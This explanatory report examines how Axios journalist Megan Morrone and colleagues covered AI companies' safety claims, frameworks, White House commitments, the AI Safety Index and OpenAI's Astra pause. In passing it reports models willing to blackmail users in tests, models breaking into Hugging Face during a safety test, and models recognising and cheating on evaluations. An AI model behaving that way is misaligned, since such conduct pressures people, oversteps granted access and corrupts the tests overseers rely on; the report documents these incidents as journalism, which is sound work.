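# Megan Morrone's Axios coverage of AI companies' safety claims and commitments

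## Who is Megan Morrone, and which Axios coverage is Morrone's?

Megan Morrone is a technology journalist who has been an editor since September 2023 at Axios, an American news organisation known for short bulleted stories. Morrone writes some of these stories and edits many issues of Axios AI+, a weekday newsletter on artificial intelligence. The companies that appear most often in this coverage include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. All of them tell the public that they work to keep their models safe. Few readers will ever open the technical documents behind such statements. They read a few hundred words of journalism instead, so it matters how the journalist handles the claims. It also takes some work to establish which of the coverage is Morrone's.

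### Career

Morrone started out at Microsoft, editing web content about security and privacy, according to *Megan Morrone*, a profile on The Org, a site that maps company staffs. Morrone then spent years hosting and producing podcasts at TWiT, the network behind *This Week in Tech*, and later ran Debugger, a gadget and consumer technology publication that started in 2020 on the publishing platform Medium. From June 2021 to November 2022, Morrone was a senior editor at Protocol, a technology news site, and launched its Workplace section with a team of six reporters.

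Morrone next did contract work at Morning Brew, a newsletter publisher. IT Brew's *Megan Morrone* describes a period as interim editor of HR Brew and lists stories on passwords, cloud bills, layoffs and a security firm that used AI hallucinations in phishing tests. Roush (2023) reported in *Axios hires Morrone as tech editor* on 7 September that Morrone would start at Axios the following week.

Morrone has a generalist's background, strong on consumer technology and office life, with no AI safety beat. The topics are still varied. The two stories featured on the author page, Axios' *Megan Morrone*, both from spring 2026, are about egg freezing and public fear of AI.

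The first companies made their safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, about two months before Morrone joined Axios, so any Axios coverage of the announcement at the time is someone else's work.

### Bylines and editing credits

Morrone is one of several people who shape Axios's AI coverage. *Mills to cover AI for Axios* (Roush, 2026) listed four reporters on the AI team in February 2026: Ina Fried, Madison Mills, Ashley Gold and Maria Curi. Above them, managing editor Scott Rosenberg oversaw technology coverage in both Silicon Valley and Washington, according to his author page (Axios, *Scott Rosenberg*). In August 2026 Axios hired Bradley Olson from The Wall Street Journal to lead AI and technology reporting (Roush, 2026, *Axios hires Olson as ME for AI and technology coverage*). Morrone ranks somewhere between the reporters and Olson.

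The editing credit is a single line at the foot of the newsletter. Axios thanked Morrone for editing the issues of 22 October (Axios, 2025) and 29 June (Axios, 2026). A newsletter editor normally cuts items to length, questions the writer about weak points and shares responsibility for what is published, so Morrone probably shares responsibility for a claim that ran unchallenged in an issue Morrone edited. But readers can't tell from the credit who wrote an item, who chose it or what Morrone changed. Some items are also shortened versions of longer stories on the site, which another editor may have handled first.

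Nor does every issue belong to Morrone. Axios (2026) thanked Mackenzie Weinger for editing the issue of 9 February, and Axios closed another issue with thanks to a copy editor alone. So Axios's output falls under three labels:

- A *bylined story* carries Morrone's name, alone or with others. Morrone answers for its reporting and its wording.
- An *edited newsletter* is an issue of AI+ that thanks Morrone for editing it. Morrone shares responsibility for the issue, but the credit is no evidence of authorship.
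- *Other Axios work* is everything else, however close to Morrone's subject.

One of the most important safety stories Axios published in 2026 shows no connection to Morrone. In that November scoop, Madison Mills reported from more than two dozen sources that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) carried the story in a different newsletter, Axios AM, and credited a different editor.

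Some Axios items are hard to attribute because text-only copies of the pages often omit the writers' names. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), the 2 October 2026 issue, has a writer's name under each main item on its full web page. The plain text of the 25 June issue (Axios, 2026) opens with a greeting from "Mady" and closes with thanks to Morrone. In between, someone writes in the first person about years spent covering cybersecurity and about handing expense reports to AI agents, but nothing identifies that person, so a reader could easily credit the wrong writer. Where no name survives, authorship is unconfirmed and the item should not be attributed to Morrone.

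### What the companies promise

A safety claim, in the ordinary sense, describes a product as it is now, for example by saying that a model resists a certain kind of misuse or that a setting protects certain data. Two other kinds of statement need definitions.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company has no legal obligation to keep. The best-known set is the White House commitments, eight promises on AI safety, security and trust. A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some staff or customers. A reporter can much more easily show that a company has broken a specific promise, such as "We will publish a report on each new model", than a vague one, such as "We will prioritise research on risks".

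A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The company names a capability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, sets a threshold, and tests new models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. The company writes the thresholds, usually runs the tests itself, and can rewrite the policy later. Still, unlike a slogan, a framework is a dated text that a journalist can compare with what the company then did.

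### Smart Brevity

Axios reporters write in a house format called Smart Brevity. A 2025 job advertisement for an AI+ co-author, reproduced by Roush (2025) in *Axios seeks a senior tech reporter*, describes it as the company's "core writing style". Bold labels give the purpose of each short paragraph or group of bullets. The fullest definitions of these labels come from Axios HQ, which sells software for writing workplace updates in the same style, so they are written for corporate communicators rather than reporters. The middle column below paraphrases Axios HQ's *Axioms cut read time and boost comprehension*, and the right-hand column applies each label to a story about a safety claim.

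| Label | Purpose | In a story about a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| What's new | The most important detail | Usually the company's announcement |
| Why it matters | How the news affects the reader | The stakes if the claim is true, or false |
| The big picture | A broad or growing trend | Rivals making similar claims |
| By the numbers | Key statistics | Test scores, with little room for the method |
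| How it works | The steps of a process | What a safeguard does |
| Between the lines | Nuance and analysis | The reporter's reading of motives and gaps |
| Yes, but | A qualification or counterpoint | The usual home of doubt |
| What to watch | Possible developments | Whether the company follows through |
| What's next | The next step | A release date, a vote, a new rule |
| The bottom line | A clear closing point | A verdict in a sentence |
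| Go deeper | A link to further reading | The company's document, if the writer links to it |

Axios journalists also use other labels. "Driving the news" introduces the event behind the story, "Catch up quick" gives background, "What they're saying" contains quotations, and "The other side" gives a rival account.

*Smart Brevity 101*, a guide to the format from Axios HQ's series of tips for workplace writers, recommends putting the most important detail in one opening sentence and cutting whatever the reader already knows. It promises text about 50% shorter "with all the same important substance", but offers no test of whether the substance is preserved. *How Axios is reinventing text journalism with smart brevity* describes the standard opening screen as a headline, an image and two paragraphs with bold labels, designed for readers who spend an average of 26 seconds on an article.

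A lead item in AI+ has room to report a safety claim, but not to reconstruct the test behind it. The issue of 22 October 2025 ran to 1,148 words, and its lead item, on OpenAI's new web browser Atlas, took up a little over 400 of them. In that space a reporter can state the claim, say who made it, link to the document, quote one outsider and add a reservation. If a company announced that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests, a reader would need to know which requests were used, who wrote them, how many attempts each one got, and whether the tested model was the one on sale. Explaining that properly would take up most of the item.

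The advice to cut what is familiar is particularly risky for safety stories. "Nobody outside the company has checked this" may be true week after week, so an editor following that advice is likely to cut it. A reader who stops after the first screen will also miss a doubt that appears under "Yes, but" near the end. Both problems can be avoided, and the Atlas item, for example, mentions privacy and security risks in its first sentence.

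### The deal with OpenAI

Axios also does business with OpenAI, one of the companies it covers. On 15 January 2025 they announced a three-year agreement under which OpenAI would pay for new Axios Local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Axios (2025) reported the same day that ChatGPT would also use Axios journalism in its answers, with attribution and links, and that Axios could build its own tools on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI (2025) presented the agreement as part of its support for a healthy news ecosystem. In *Axios, OpenAI go big in local*, Axios's chief executive, VandeHei (2025), added that all staff now had OpenAI's business software and that Axios wanted AI for production, distribution and sales, "not to report stories".

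OpenAI has since announced money for nine more local newsletters, bringing the total to thirteen, in *A Different Path on Local News*, a 2026 company newsletter introduced by its head of economic policy, Cohen. The companies keep the price confidential, though VandeHei called it "significant" in Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) and insisted that "nothing we do depends on OpenAI".

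The most searching account is *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026), by Issie Lapowsky in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Lapowsky reported that the deal lets OpenAI train its models on Axios's free published stories, and that neither company would say whether Axios had given up the right to sue. VandeHei described the agreement as a financial transaction at a fair price. VandeHei told Lapowsky that the contract is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted: "There's an assumption that we're gonna write what we write." VandeHei thinks readers should judge whether the coverage is biased.

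Axios does a poor job of disclosing its deal with OpenAI, which makes it harder for readers to judge the coverage. According to CJR, Axios leaves the deal out of most of its OpenAI coverage unless the story concerns media deals. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), which does concern one, ends with a disclosure of the licensing agreement, the local funding and the AI tools, followed by the sentence "Axios has editorial independence." The text of the AI+ issues that Morrone edited on 22 October 2025 and 25 June 2026 contains no such notice, although the first led with OpenAI's browser and the second with a report on OpenAI's coding tool, "shared first with Axios". The disclosure is 40 words long, short enough to fit in a newsletter.

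None of this is evidence that the money changed a story. Lapowsky reported no case of OpenAI influencing coverage, and noted that Axios kept reporting damaging allegations, including those about ChatGPT's alleged role in teenagers' suicides. An anonymous staff member did describe unease in the newsroom about the lack of transparency. Lapowsky's account does not mention Morrone.

### Five questions for a story

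A story about a company's safety claim can be good or bad whoever wrote it and whoever funds the publisher. Five questions help to tell:

1. Does the writer attribute the claim? "OpenAI says it won't train on browsing data" is a different sentence from "Atlas won't train on browsing data."
2. Did the writer consult the underlying document, such as the framework, the test report or the court filing, and quote it or link to it?
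3. Does the story quote someone independent? An outsider with a stake does not qualify. In the issue of 29 April, Axios (2026) cited an unnamed investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic on the two companies' prospects, which is useful market colour and no kind of check.
4. Does the story give the company's reply? A refusal counts, provided the writer records it, as Fried did in October 2026 when OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment on whether they pay for Wikipedia's data.
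5. Does the writer state what remains unverified?

Some of the questions matter more than others. A lightly rewritten press release can pass the ones about attribution, the document and the company's reply, but it is much less likely to include an independent voice or a plain statement of what nobody has checked.

The Atlas item is mixed. The writer attributes the promise about training data to OpenAI, quotes the browser's own warning that attackers could break its safeguards, and gives OpenAI's position ample space. Under "Yes, but" the writer raises two sensible worries, targeted advertising and government access to the data. But the writer cites no independent security researcher and doesn't say whether anyone outside OpenAI had tried the protections listed.

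## How do Morrone's own stories treat companies' claims that their products are safe?

Three Axios pieces related to product safety clearly credit Morrone as the writer, all from the first half of 2026. One covers the mistakes AI tools make, one gives advice on using chatbots, and one reports on a conference. Morrone is wary of the industry in two of them, but never checks a named company's safety claim against that company's own evidence.

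Other Axios stories come closer to doing that, including one on Claude and one on OpenAI's video tool Sora. Their text doesn't include a writer's name, though Morrone co-edited the newsletters that led with them. None of the stories on AI errors, the conference, Claude or Sora includes a correction in its text, and there appears to be no published criticism of them.

### Errors and overconfidence

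AI companies have spent years trying to stop their models from hallucinating, or stating invented facts as true. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), Morrone argues that reducing these errors could make the remaining ones more dangerous. People are less likely to notice a false but plausible citation than an absurd answer, and they may stop checking a tool if it is right often enough. Axios (2026) ran a short version in its Axios AM newsletter on the same day, 30 May, credited with "Axios' Meg Morrone writes".

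Morrone supports the argument with research, not company announcements. At Yale School of Medicine, first-year students revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI drafts, and the quality generally held up, but the drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. In a Harvard study, professionals at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's answers, and the harder they pushed, the more it responded with flattery and other kinds of persuasion. Morrone also quotes Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who calls AI systems "plausibility engines" and not "truth engines". Morrone discloses that Klein is also co-founder and technology chief of a company, Scaled Cognition, which makes Klein at best a partly independent source.

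The headline's "more confidently than ever" is a claim about change over time, but the story doesn't compare this year's models with last year's. Morrone also doesn't name the model in the Harvard study or say when the study took place, so readers can't tell whether current products behave the same way.

Morrone also doesn't attribute any claim to a named AI developer. She writes that "AI boosters" insist on keeping a human in the loop and that "AI companies" have improved accuracy, "but not 100%". Because she accuses nobody in particular, nobody has to reply, and readers have no specific promise to check a year later. The story covers independent evidence and remaining uncertainty well, but barely addresses who made the claims or how the company responds.

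The Axios AM version kept Morrone's warning but dropped every study cited to support it. Morrone may have had no part in that cut, since AM credits a different editor, Katie Lewis.

Three months earlier, in the evening newsletter *Axios Finish Line*, Morrone (2026) had told readers to treat a chatbot as a collaborator and check its work. Part of the evidence was an "AI Fluency Index" that Anthropic had published that day, on how well people use Claude. Anthropic benefits if people use Claude more, though Morrone makes clear that the tools are Anthropic's. The advice is sensible, but Morrone wrote in the May story that double-checking can use up the hours the tool saved.

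### The summit story

*AI optimism collides with public fear* (2026), featured on Morrone's Axios author page, reports what speakers said at Axios's own AI+DC Summit on 25 March 2026. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, called AI an "equalizer" and urged rival companies to cooperate on shared "core values" around safety. Morrone does not ask what those values are or whether Meta keeps to them.

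Morrone edited the next day's issue of AI+, which led with the story. A list of links further down mentioned that Meta and YouTube had lost a case brought by a woman who blamed them for her social media addiction. They owed her $3 million. A clause connecting the story to the case would have given readers a reason to question the talk of core values.

Morrone did better with Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, because she told readers what he left out as well as quoting him. When pressed on jobs, child safety and rising costs, Kratsios kept returning to President Trump's pledge on energy prices, and Morrone wrote that he did so instead of giving "new specifics on AI guardrails".

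The critics in the story are two senators. Mark Warner warned that AI companies would face "pitchforks" from left and right if they ignored the public, and Josh Hawley said that no profit justified "destroying children's lives". Both are independent of the companies, but neither is an authority on whether a given model is safe. The contrast between optimism and fear also makes safety sound like a matter of mood, although researchers can investigate some of what people fear, such as chatbots' effects on children. The story attributes its claims properly but does little else to address the five questions, which may be all that a report on one day's speeches can do.

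### Anthropic's study of emotional conversations

On 26 June 2025 Axios published *How Claude became an emotional support bot*, an exclusive about Anthropic's research into its own users. An article index links the story to Morrone, but neither its text nor the newsletter version names the writer, so her authorship is unconfirmed. Axios thanked Scott Rosenberg and Morrone for editing the issue of the AI+ newsletter that led with the story.

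Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations with adults on free and Pro accounts. Anthropic sampled these at random from 6 to 18 April 2025, according to its *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025). It removed requests for written content, such as stories and blog posts, and kept "affective" conversations, in which people wanted personal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the original set. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

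To protect privacy, Anthropic used Clio, an automated tool that groups conversations and reports patterns. Claude sorted the conversations. To check its labels, three human raters labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. Their labels for the type of conversation matched Claude's 84.3% of the time.

The researchers then measured how users' tone changed. In conversations with at least six user messages, a small Claude model rated the first three and the last three on a five-point scale from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1). Tone ended slightly more positive on average, but according to the appendix, the changes clustered near zero and the most common result was no change.

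Even the small average shift is hard to interpret. People tend to open such a conversation by describing a problem, and Anthropic concedes in a footnote that they may just use more neutral language later. Someone who begins in a negative tone and ends with a flat "ok, thanks" would be scored as improving by half a point. Anthropic also instructed the model to ignore what the user was talking about, giving the example "I feel such peace thinking about death", which the model should rate as positive. That may be a reasonable way to measure tone, but it is a poor way to detect danger, so "the absence of clear negative spirals" is weaker evidence of safety than Anthropic suggests when it calls the finding "reassuring".

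Anthropic acknowledged other limits. Its study made no causal claim about anyone's wellbeing and didn't follow individuals over time, so it could show little about dependency. It also left out delusions, conspiracy theories and extreme use.

Morrone reported much of this, including the 2.9%, the roleplay figures, a clear account of Clio, and most of the limits. Miles McCain, one of the researchers, told Axios that the team couldn't claim lasting emotional benefits. But the story's opening sentence is too strong. Morrone wrote that people who discuss emotional issues with Claude "tend to grow more positive", while Anthropic wrote "slightly" and its appendix shows that many conversations didn't change. The sentence also describes a change in people, though Anthropic measured their wording. Morrone later warns that measuring "expressed sentiment" can be limited, but doesn't explain why.

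The story also leaves out the sample size, which eWeek gave, and the fact that Claude graded the conversations. Under "Yes, but", it objects that chatbots make bad therapists because they are so eager to please, but it omits the best evidence available for that objection. One of Anthropic's four key findings was that Claude resisted or refused something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. Anthropic itself worried about "endless empathy". The figure doesn't prove that Claude flatters people, since many requests need no resistance.

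Two of the three people quoted work for Anthropic. The third, the physician and researcher Eric Topol, is an outsider and asked for "large, rigorous trials" that last longer. Topol's words are about the field in general and don't show whether Topol had examined this study. *Anthropic says Claude helps emotionally support users* (2025), a ZDNET report, has a headline that ends "we're not convinced".

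The story's first sentence attributes the research to Anthropic, so readers could hardly miss that the company was studying its own product. Morrone doesn't explain why that matters. Anthropic chose the questions and held the data, and outsiders couldn't easily repeat the work because the conversations are private. But Morrone handles the sales talk well. Before quoting Alexandra Sanderford, Anthropic's head of safeguards, who says that safety is "deeply ingrained in everything that we do", Morrone notes that Anthropic "pitches" Claude as the more responsible choice. After the quote, Morrone mentions Claude's willingness to blackmail users in test scenarios.

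The story therefore does well at attributing claims, using the document, including an outside voice and giving the company's side. It only half meets the last criterion, because nearly all the doubts it reports about the study are Anthropic's own. The shortened version for AI+ cuts some of the explanation of the method but keeps every point under "Yes, but", which was probably the right choice for readers with five minutes.

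### The launch of Sora

OpenAI released Sora, which makes realistic video from written instructions, on 9 December 2024. Axios' *With OpenAI's Sora, the AI video flood is here* (2024) led AI+ the next day, and Axios thanked Morrone and Rosenberg for editing the issue. The text again doesn't include the writer's name.

Morrone relied on OpenAI's launch statements to describe Sora's safeguards. OpenAI said it would limit uploads of images of people, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said moderation would start "a little conservative". The newsletter version of the story left out the point about moderation. The Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) put the restriction on depicting people in its headline and first sentence.

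The Axios story left out the safety measures OpenAI described in the system card, the safety document that accompanied the launch. These included an adults-only rule and stricter moderation of uploads showing minors. OpenAI had also recruited red teamers, outsiders who try to make a product do things it shouldn't, in nine countries, and they had tested more than 15,000 generations since September. Because the story didn't mention this testing, it gave readers no reason to ask what the red teamers had managed to produce. The story's only outside assessment came from the reviewer Marques Brownlee and concerned picture quality, such as objects that vanish when something moves in front of them.

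In her story on OpenAI's release of Sora, Morrone is sceptical of the public but trusts the company. She predicts that users will keep pushing until "every possible awful output has been demonstrated". But she states as fact that OpenAI released Sora "precisely because it wants the results of that experiment", based on a company post about giving society time to develop norms. Sora went to paying ChatGPT customers, which suggests a more ordinary motive. Morrone also vouches for OpenAI's candour about the tool's limits: "OpenAI isn't trying to pull the wool over anyone's eyes here." A reporter can show that a company disclosed a weakness, but readers have to take this claim about its intentions on trust.

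OpenAI later abandoned Sora, which became unavailable on 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024). When Axios reported the planned shutdown in March, in an issue Morrone edited, the item focused on computing costs and business strategy. It mentioned "legal and reputational risk" in one line and did not discuss how the safeguards had performed.

### Teenagers and parental controls

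Axios's main stories on ChatGPT and teenagers have no confirmed Morrone byline, so this report treats them as other Axios work. They are still useful for comparison because OpenAI made specific promises.

Axios published *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* on 2 September 2025, a week after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI. Morrone described the deaths and lawsuits before explaining the company's plan. OpenAI would send some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer, and parents could link their accounts to their children's and receive alerts about acute distress. Morrone attributed to OpenAI the claim that these models apply safety rules more consistently, but gave no figure for the improvement.

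The opening sentence made OpenAI's promise sound firmer than it was. It said the guardrails would arrive by the end of the year, but OpenAI, quoted further down, committed only to "a focused effort" to launch as many as possible. Two weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI is building a ChatGPT for teens* (2025) included age prediction, software that guesses whether a user is under 18, in the same year-end push. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced its rollout on 20 January. That was about three weeks after the deadline Axios had reported, but it didn't break the promise OpenAI had actually made.

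Both writers doubted that teenagers would agree to link their accounts. The outside view in the 2 September story came from Kate O'Loughlin, head of the children's media company SuperAwesome, who had spoken to Axios the week before the announcement. The Oman Observer carried stronger evidence. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, called parental controls "very easy for teens to bypass", and the safety chief at Character.AI, a chatbot company with similar controls, had said they were not widely used.

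The age prediction story quotes no one outside OpenAI. It reports the company's assurance that ChatGPT will use the under-18 version whenever the software is unsure of a user's age. That is a sensible default, but it doesn't help when the software confidently mistakes a child for an adult, and Morrone didn't ask how often that happens. Neither September story mentions Axios's deal with OpenAI.

Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the promised version arrived on 18 August, eleven months after the announcement. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI still estimates users' ages and doesn't verify them. OpenAI also told Fortune that it had stopped the teen version from suggesting that it has feelings for the user. Morrone had raised a broader remedy in September 2025, which was to stop designing chatbots "to act like any person at all".

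### Who tests the models

Morrone has no confirmed bylined story on model testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, which names no writer, came after OpenAI's models broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026. Outside testers told Axios that companies sometimes gave them days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get. Many had to share one access point with strict usage limits, so they couldn't run large tests before release. Models had also begun to recognise tests and cheat on them.

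The story draws well on independent sources but quotes no response from OpenAI or any other frontier developer about the access they give testers. Some of the critics it quotes run testing organisations, which would benefit from longer and better-funded evaluations. The story also explains why a quotation from an outside tester may do little to settle whether a product is safe. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, said companies let testers in voluntarily and, "as a result, you have to stay on their good side."

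## How have Morrone's stories and newsletter covered commitments, safety policies and staff departures?

Morrone seems to have covered these subjects only as an editor. Morrone's Axios author page shows no story about safety promises or departing staff, and searches for Morrone's name found none, though Morrone could have written one without a byline. Morrone edited at least four issues of AI+ on these subjects, dated 3 December 2025 and 12 February, 19 August and 2 September 2026. The rest of Axios's coverage has a colleague's byline or none, so it is not counted here as Morrone's.

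### The promises to the White House

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the seven companies that made the first White House commitments in July 2023. They promised to let testers attack their models before release, share information about risks with governments and each other, guard unreleased models against theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish each model's abilities and limits, research the risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that President Biden had called the commitments "real" and "concrete", but found that the companies were keeping them unevenly.

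In 2025 Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each with a clear test of whether a company had met it. They scored 16 companies on their public actions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

Under this method, a company that protects its models well but publishes nothing about it gets no credit, so Apple's 13% may partly reflect secrecy. OpenAI's 83% also doesn't mean that its products are 83% safe.

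Even so, the scoring gives a reporter thirty specific questions to put to each company. Neither Morrone's known stories nor the four newsletter issues use it or check the promises in any other way. The commitments are still relevant because they remained in place when President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

### The AI Safety Index

The newsletter's 3 December 2025 issue came closer to checking companies against a standard. In the third item, Axios reported that no leading AI company had "adequate guardrails in place" against catastrophic misuse or loss of control, citing the winter edition of the AI Safety Index. Outside reviewers grade companies in the index for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. No company scored above a D for "existential safety".

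The main facts match the index. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025) also reported that every company got a D or an F in that category. Axios said this was the second edition in a row with no grade above D, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) confirms that. One reviewer of the summer edition complained that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping human-level AI under control.

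But that complaint is about plans, and the Axios item extends it to guardrails. The reviewers rely largely on what companies disclose. They can establish that a company has shown no convincing plan for controlling a future system, which is worrying, but they haven't tested every safeguard it runs today. The headline, "AI firms flunk existential risk planning", is right to focus on planning, but "flunk" is slightly inaccurate because Anthropic got a D, not an F.

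The writer also said that Anthropic had the highest overall score but didn't give the grade, a C+, which OpenAI also got. Both companies earned As and Bs for information sharing, risk assessment and governance, so readers who saw those marks beside a D needed the overall grade to make sense of them.

The item includes no company responses, and the writer interviewed nobody. Besides the index, it cites only two Axios founders, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, on the results, saying that China needs to act too. The writer noted that the institute called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, and that Elon Musk, whose company xAI was among those graded, signed the letter calling for it. That gives attentive readers some idea of the institute's politics, but the item doesn't explain who the reviewers were or how they worked.

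The newsletter text is almost identical to the web version, Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025), so Morrone can't have lost any of this in the editing. An editor could still have asked her to include the C+ or to link the story to the issue's lead item. That item listed safety among three pressures on OpenAI's Sam Altman and discussed lawsuits and parental controls, but didn't mention that OpenAI had just received a poor grade.

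### Weaker promises to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 3 March, an unsigned Axios story, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, reported that the company had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. The story quoted the new policy, in which Anthropic promises to delay building or releasing models as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

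The story is short, but it helpfully quotes the policy itself. Unfortunately, the quotation starts mid-thought, and the writer doesn't explain what "this" refers to. As quoted, the sentence makes any delay depend on Anthropic believing that it is well ahead of its rivals. If Anthropic decides that its rivals have caught up, the promise no longer applies, however dangerous the model. The writer doesn't explain this or quote the old wording, so readers can't tell from the story how much the policy changed.

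The story leaves out Anthropic's explanation. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. This argument has some merit, because if one careful company stops, a less careful developer may build the dangerous model anyway. But Anthropic could have made the same argument when it made the original promise. Model Republic also notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

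The writer reported Claude's rise to the top of Apple's download chart under the label "The other side", where a reader might expect Kaplan's argument. Claude had gained users after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Its popularity with customers has little to do with whether the new policy is sound.

The writer interviewed only Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark blamed the companies for the race they complain about, saying they should have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He called Anthropic the "most striking" case because it had talked "such a big game about safety". The story describes Tegmark as a longstanding critic of unregulated AI but doesn't mention that his institute grades Anthropic.

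Other critics would have given readers a different argument. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected that Anthropic's policy had focused on future catastrophes from the start and neglected the harm chatbots do now. Fortune (2026) described the Pentagon dispute as a sign that too few executives and officials controlled the technology. Tegmark and Khlaaf both think Anthropic's policy is inadequate, but restoring every promise to pause would not by itself address Khlaaf's objection.

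Axios covered the subject again on 7 July in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, based on the summer edition of the index. The article's text doesn't name a writer either. Ina Fried of Axios discussed the findings on the radio in WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), so Fried may have written the article.

The July story explains where the grades come from better than December's does. Seven reviewers used 37 indicators in six categories, and five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. The writer warned that the institute "has long advocated aggressive action" and that its panel included several people with serious worries about advanced AI, among them the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. Readers of an advocacy group's report card need to know this because a panel with different worries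 might have weighted the grades differently, though that doesn't make these grades wrong.

The central finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or eliminated" promises to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The writer didn't say which companies had eliminated their promises and which had only weakened them, and so might still have to act on them. The story also doesn't quote any of the old or new policies.

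None of the four companies accused of retreating replies in the story, and the writer doesn't say whether Axios asked them. Only Mistral replies, a French developer that wasn't among the four but had received a failing grade. It made a fair objection to that grade, complaining that the index penalises open models, which customers can download and fit with their own safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) confirms the grades Axios printed and adds some useful detail:

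| Company | Winter 2025, overall | Summer 2026, overall | Summer 2026, safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |

Axios reported Meta's rise and xAI's fall in the rankings but didn't mention that OpenAI had slipped from a C+ to a C. In the last column, the four companies accused of retreating from their commitments still had the best marks of all nine for their safety frameworks. They had made more detailed promises than the others, so they had more to take back. A reader who knew only about the retreat might wrongly conclude that xAI or DeepSeek had behaved better.

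Tegmark is again the main source, quoted on the race, on military work and on the influence of the institute's own survey. Russell made his most alarming remark, about AI systems "launching nuclear weapons in tests", at a UN conference, and it reached the story through a campaigner's post on X. The March and July stories explain one institute's view of the problem in detail but include almost none of the reasoning of the companies that changed their policies.

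### OpenAI's pause

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work on its models and slowing the release of a new one, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company was doing, at least briefly, what its critics had been asking for. The next day's issue of AI+, which Morrone edited, led with the news. The text of the lead item doesn't name a writer.

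Axios gave both sides of the disagreement. It included Anthropic's statement, made a few days earlier, that the safeguards in a 186-page report made a pause of its own unnecessary. It also noted that neither company was stopping, and quoted two outsiders on the pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought its length would depend partly on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its developers intended.

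The explanation of the pause is muddled, though, because it confuses two dangers. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is dangerous in the wrong hands even if it obeys every instruction, while a misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, whatever its skill. The cybersecurity threshold is about the first danger. But Axios quoted Altman saying that OpenAI would act if capabilities outstripped "the pace of safety and alignment", and took this as a sign that Astra was misaligned, which he hadn't said in that quotation. Altman had told another journalist that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", which is better evidence, though he didn't single out Astra.

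OpenAI also told Axios that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company was changing its rules just as a model might have reached their highest level, which raises the question of whether the new version would make release easier. Axios had reported six weeks earlier that companies were weakening this kind of promise, but the August item doesn't make the connection. It mentions that OpenAI shared the news with Axios first, but not that the two companies have a commercial agreement.

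Two weeks later, on 2 September, Axios reported in another issue Morrone edited that OpenAI would soon release Astra broadly. The company now said that the model *had* reached the critical threshold, and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. The writer saw a tension between reassuring regulators and impressing investors, and predicted that both companies' statements would alternate between caution and optimism.

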